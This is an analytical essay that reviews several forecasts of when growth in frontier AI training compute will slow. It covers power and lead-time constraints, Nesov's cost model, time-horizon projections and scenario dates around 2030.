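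Power is a bigger problem for the stock than for any one run. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 needed very roughly 20 gigawatts. If each year the stock grows 2.5-fold and chips become 1.4 times as efficient, its power needs would rise to about 115 gigawatts in 2028 and 360 in 2030. Epoch AI thought in 2024 that going much beyond 100 gigawatts would take an unprecedented effort. If AI's power demand only doubles between 2026 and 2030, as in the headline of Morales's article, the stock can grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

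That headline figure may be too low, as past forecasts of AI spending have been. Still, the stock seems unlikely to grow 2.5-fold every year until 2030. This makes a wide growth gap more likely towards the end of the decade, even if developers can power the training runs.

### Longer lead times

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, gives a reason why training growth could slow before funding runs out. Nobody knows how much a cluster a thousand times larger would earn, so investors prefer to fund a smaller increase and see what it earns before deciding on the next. They have to wait longer when the increase is larger.

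| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

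Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

The delay adds up to five years, even though growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, because the waits accumulate. At 2.2-fold a year, that growth takes about five yearly steps, and each step lengthens the lead time by about four months. If every step has to wait for the results of the one before, the extra waits are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total.

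The result is sensitive to the estimate of one year per tenfold increase. Near the end of their article, Edelman and Ho write as if the figure were eight months and call four months plausible. By the same calculation, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2033, and four months would put it in about 2032.

The argument also depends on investors waiting to see returns, and so far they have waited less than it requires. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion over two decades, long before anyone can know the returns. Construction has also sped up. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects that it will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028.

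A developer can also skip the wait by taking over a finished site, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but this doesn't add to the world's compute stock. The argument is therefore stronger for the total stock than for a single developer, because contracts between AI companies don't speed up the construction of chip factories.

Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep growing training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years, until late 2026 or 2027, by moving compute from other uses into training. That estimate looks slightly short. If OpenAI's total compute grew threefold a year, its largest run's share of that total would have to grow 1.7-fold a year to sustain fivefold growth. Raising final runs from 10% to 40% of R&D compute would allow this for about 2.7 years, until mid-2028.

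### Nesov on the cost of one training system

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) tracks the cost of the largest training system rather than the total compute stock. GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 A100s in 2022, and the frontier models of 2024 were trained on about 100,000 H100s. For 2026, Nesov expected 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Computing power would then have grown 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year.

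The cost of a frontier training system was rising 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that rate, it would reach $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, systems improve only as fast as computing power per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Systems would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold would take until about 2050. In a shorter version of the argument, Nesov dates the slowdown to 2027–2029.

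Nesov's forecast for 2026 was good. In July 2026, Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, about what 450,000 Blackwell chips provide. The $140 billion for his 2028 system also looks more affordable than it did, at about an eighth of the hyperscalers' expected capital spending that year. But that system would have the equivalent of about 15 million H100s, four times what Epoch AI projects for Hyperion at the start of 2028. Between Colossus 2 and Hyperion, the largest site grows only about 2.2-fold a year. To match Nesov's forecast, developers would have to train across several sites.

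The fall to 1.4-fold growth a year is probably too abrupt. Under the analysts' spending forecasts, the stock would still grow about 1.8-fold in 2028 and 1.5-fold in 2029, and a developer could also keep raising its share of the stock. Growth of 1.4-fold a year is therefore a better guess for the 2030s than for 2029.

Someone who replied to Nesov preferred to start from chip supply, and expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold a year. Together, these give growth of about 1.56-fold a year and bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. The two approaches differ much more on how slow growth gets than on when it slows.

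Nesov thinks text will run short at about the same time. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token learn best with more text per active parameter than models that use all of them. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on such a model might need 1,400 trillion tokens, but the largest disclosed datasets had about 40 trillion. Developers can repeat text several times before the repetition stops helping much. They can also use the compute for video or reinforcement learning, so a shortage of text wouldn't necessarily make the largest runs smaller.

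### When the leading developers run out of room

Josh You's 2026 forecast for Epoch AI comes closest to the argument that training runs cannot keep outgrowing the total AI compute stock. He predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will use up most of the room for such growth within a few years. After that, he thinks frontier developers will slow down, dominate the industry, or both.

OpenAI's plans give a rough date for the slowdown. According to You, OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, and its chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, OpenAI would have about 21 million H100e at the end of 2027. That would be about a fifth of the operating stock, up from 11% two years earlier. If its share kept growing at that pace, it would reach 30%, a reasonable ceiling for one company, in the spring of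 2029.

You's reasoning holds up well, except that he forecasts companies' compute, not the size of their largest training runs. The largest run's share of the total stock could rise 15-fold, but only 2.7-fold of that would come from its developer gaining a larger share of it. The rest would come from compute diverted from experiments and customers. A run could therefore stay on trend after its developer's compute growth slows. It could also fall behind while that compute is still growing quickly, as may have happened in 2025 and 2026.

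| Forecast | Stock | Share | Spending | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Chip production grows 30–100% a year | One developer has 10–40% of chips and trains on 80% of them | Hundreds of billions of dollars, if developers choose to | Not necessarily before 2030 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Longer lead times for factories and power | Training's part rises for one or two years | 2.2-fold growth, then slower | Late 2026 or 2027 |
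| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025 | Not modelled | Not modelled | 2.35-fold growth until about 2028, then flat | 2027–2029 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Grows threefold a year | Top two developers go from 20% to 80% in five years | Grows about 70% a year | Within a few years |

### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI progress. They measure progress by time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the software tasks that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. METR found that the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

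Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If *A* is the quality of algorithms and *E* is experimental compute, then

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*.

When *E* grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of *A* settles at *λ*/*β* times that rate. If training and experiments also keep constant parts of R&D compute, then

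growth rate of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of R&D compute,

where *γ* measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute alone. Everything on the right except the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.45, and earlier work on OpenAI puts *λ*/*β* at about 0.95. With these values, a tenfold increase in training compute alone lengthens the time horizon 2.8-fold, and a tenfold increase in all R&D compute lengthens it 7.7-fold. For the horizon to double every seven months, R&D compute must grow 3.8-fold a year, which is close to its actual growth rate.

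The estimate of *γ* comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its compute. However, the gains seemed to level off for the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

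Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute spending, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend would suggest. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth slows.

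If growth slows to a fraction *f* of its old rate, a milestone that was *n* years away takes *n*/*f* years to reach, a delay of *n* × (1/*f* − 1) years. A four-year delay to a milestone that was due one or two years after the slowdown means that *f* is between a fifth and a third. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would then grow only about 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year, close to Nesov's figure for flat spending.

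That is much slower than the stock has been growing. If growth in OpenAI's R&D compute slowed only from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the time horizon would grow at about two-thirds of its old rate. Models would then reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability one or two years late, rather than seven. The seven-year delay is better read as the effect of spending levelling off than of developers running out of room to increase their share of the stock.

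The estimated delay could also be too short. Whitfill and colleagues saw hints of diminishing returns to compute in the largest models. When they allowed for this, the delay in reaching 50% success on one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

### If AI speeds up its own research

The model assumes that only experimental compute improves algorithms, so a million extra AI researchers would have no effect. This excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the time before any such acceleration.

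They also sketch a version that includes human researchers. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, and if that continued, halving the growth rate of compute would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same equation, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year to cancel out a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. Human hiring can't grow that fast, but AI agents might, since the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in a year, by Li's estimate, while the agents themselves improved.

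The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit the simple model well. If a developer's experimental compute keeps growing fourfold a year but the training compute of its models stays flat, the simple model predicts that the time horizon grows at about half its usual rate. Kaplan's figures suggest that many Claude models were in roughly that position, yet the analysis of Mythos Preview found over eight months of progress in two months. OpenAI's pre-training loss also began falling seven times as fast in early 2026, without a comparable jump in compute growth.

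Neither case refutes the model, since Mythos probably used much more training compute, and OpenAI may have been catching up after two bad years. Short bursts are also compatible with a steady long-run relationship, though they suggest that algorithms can improve for a while without more compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post comparing individual models, found that release date predicted task length better than training compute did. Algorithms improve and compute grows over time, so this correlation can't separate their effects, but it is what one would expect if algorithms mattered a great deal.

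Nesov is more sceptical about algorithmic progress. He thinks many improvements help only the models of their time and don't accumulate. He cites a comparison in which six years of changes to the transformer, the standard design for language models, cut the compute needed only fivefold. Others replied with examples of gains that did accumulate, at around fourfold a year.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, do expect AI to accelerate its own development. They propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to improving AI capabilities, and estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay that acceleration by only about a year. That delay is much shorter than seven years because the cap cuts compute once, whereas a lasting fall in the growth rate causes a delay that keeps getting longer. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the cap cuts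 its compute for this work about fourfold. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, its compute for this work returns to its earlier level after about a year.

Any effect on AI systems would also take time to appear. Another reply to Nesov argued that companies need time to learn to use larger clusters, and that research keeps producing gains on existing compute for some years. On that view, if compute growth slows sharply by 2029, progress will not become obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032.

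### Scenarios for the date

The table below gives the year in which growth in training compute slows to the growth rate of the stock. The projection starts at the end of 2026 with a training run that uses 0.4% of the stock's yearly compute, the same share as Grok 4. The ceilings of 2.3% and 6.3% are the cautious and ambitious values for a single company, and 4% is an intermediate value.

The low-gap row assumes that AI revenue is high enough to keep the stock growing threefold a year while training compute grows fourfold. In the other two rows, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. The stock grows 2.25-fold in the middle row, somewhat below its recent rate because power and money are limited. In the last row, the stock grows 1.8-fold, which is about the average annual rate if hyperscaler spending follows the analysts' forecasts until 2029.

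| Growth gap | Stock, growth per year | Ceiling 2.3% | Ceiling 4% | Ceiling 6.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 1.33 | 3.0 | 2033 | 2035 | 2036 |
| Middle, 2.0 | 2.25 | 2029 | **2030** | 2030 |
| High, 2.5 | 1.8 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |

The date depends more on the gap than on the ceiling. In the lower two rows, nearly tripling the ceiling moves the date by less than a year and a half, while going from the middle gap to the low one moves it by at least three and a half years. The low gap is the least likely, because it requires capital spending to more than double every year into the 2030s.

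The middle estimate of 2030 could shift by a year or two, depending on what share of the stock's yearly compute the largest training run already uses. If a secret run already uses 0.9%, training growth slows to the stock's growth rate in early 2029. If no run has exceeded Grok 4, the share is about 0.1% and the date moves to 2032, unless developers with spare chips catch up quickly. Higher utilisation and lower precision could delay the slowdown by up to two years.

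Training growth could slow sooner if developers cannot raise enough money. In the middle scenario, the run that reaches the 4% ceiling in 2030 takes about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a little more than Epoch AI thought feasible for that year. At $2 per chip-hour, adjusted for falling computing prices, that run would cost around $230 billion, slightly more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment.
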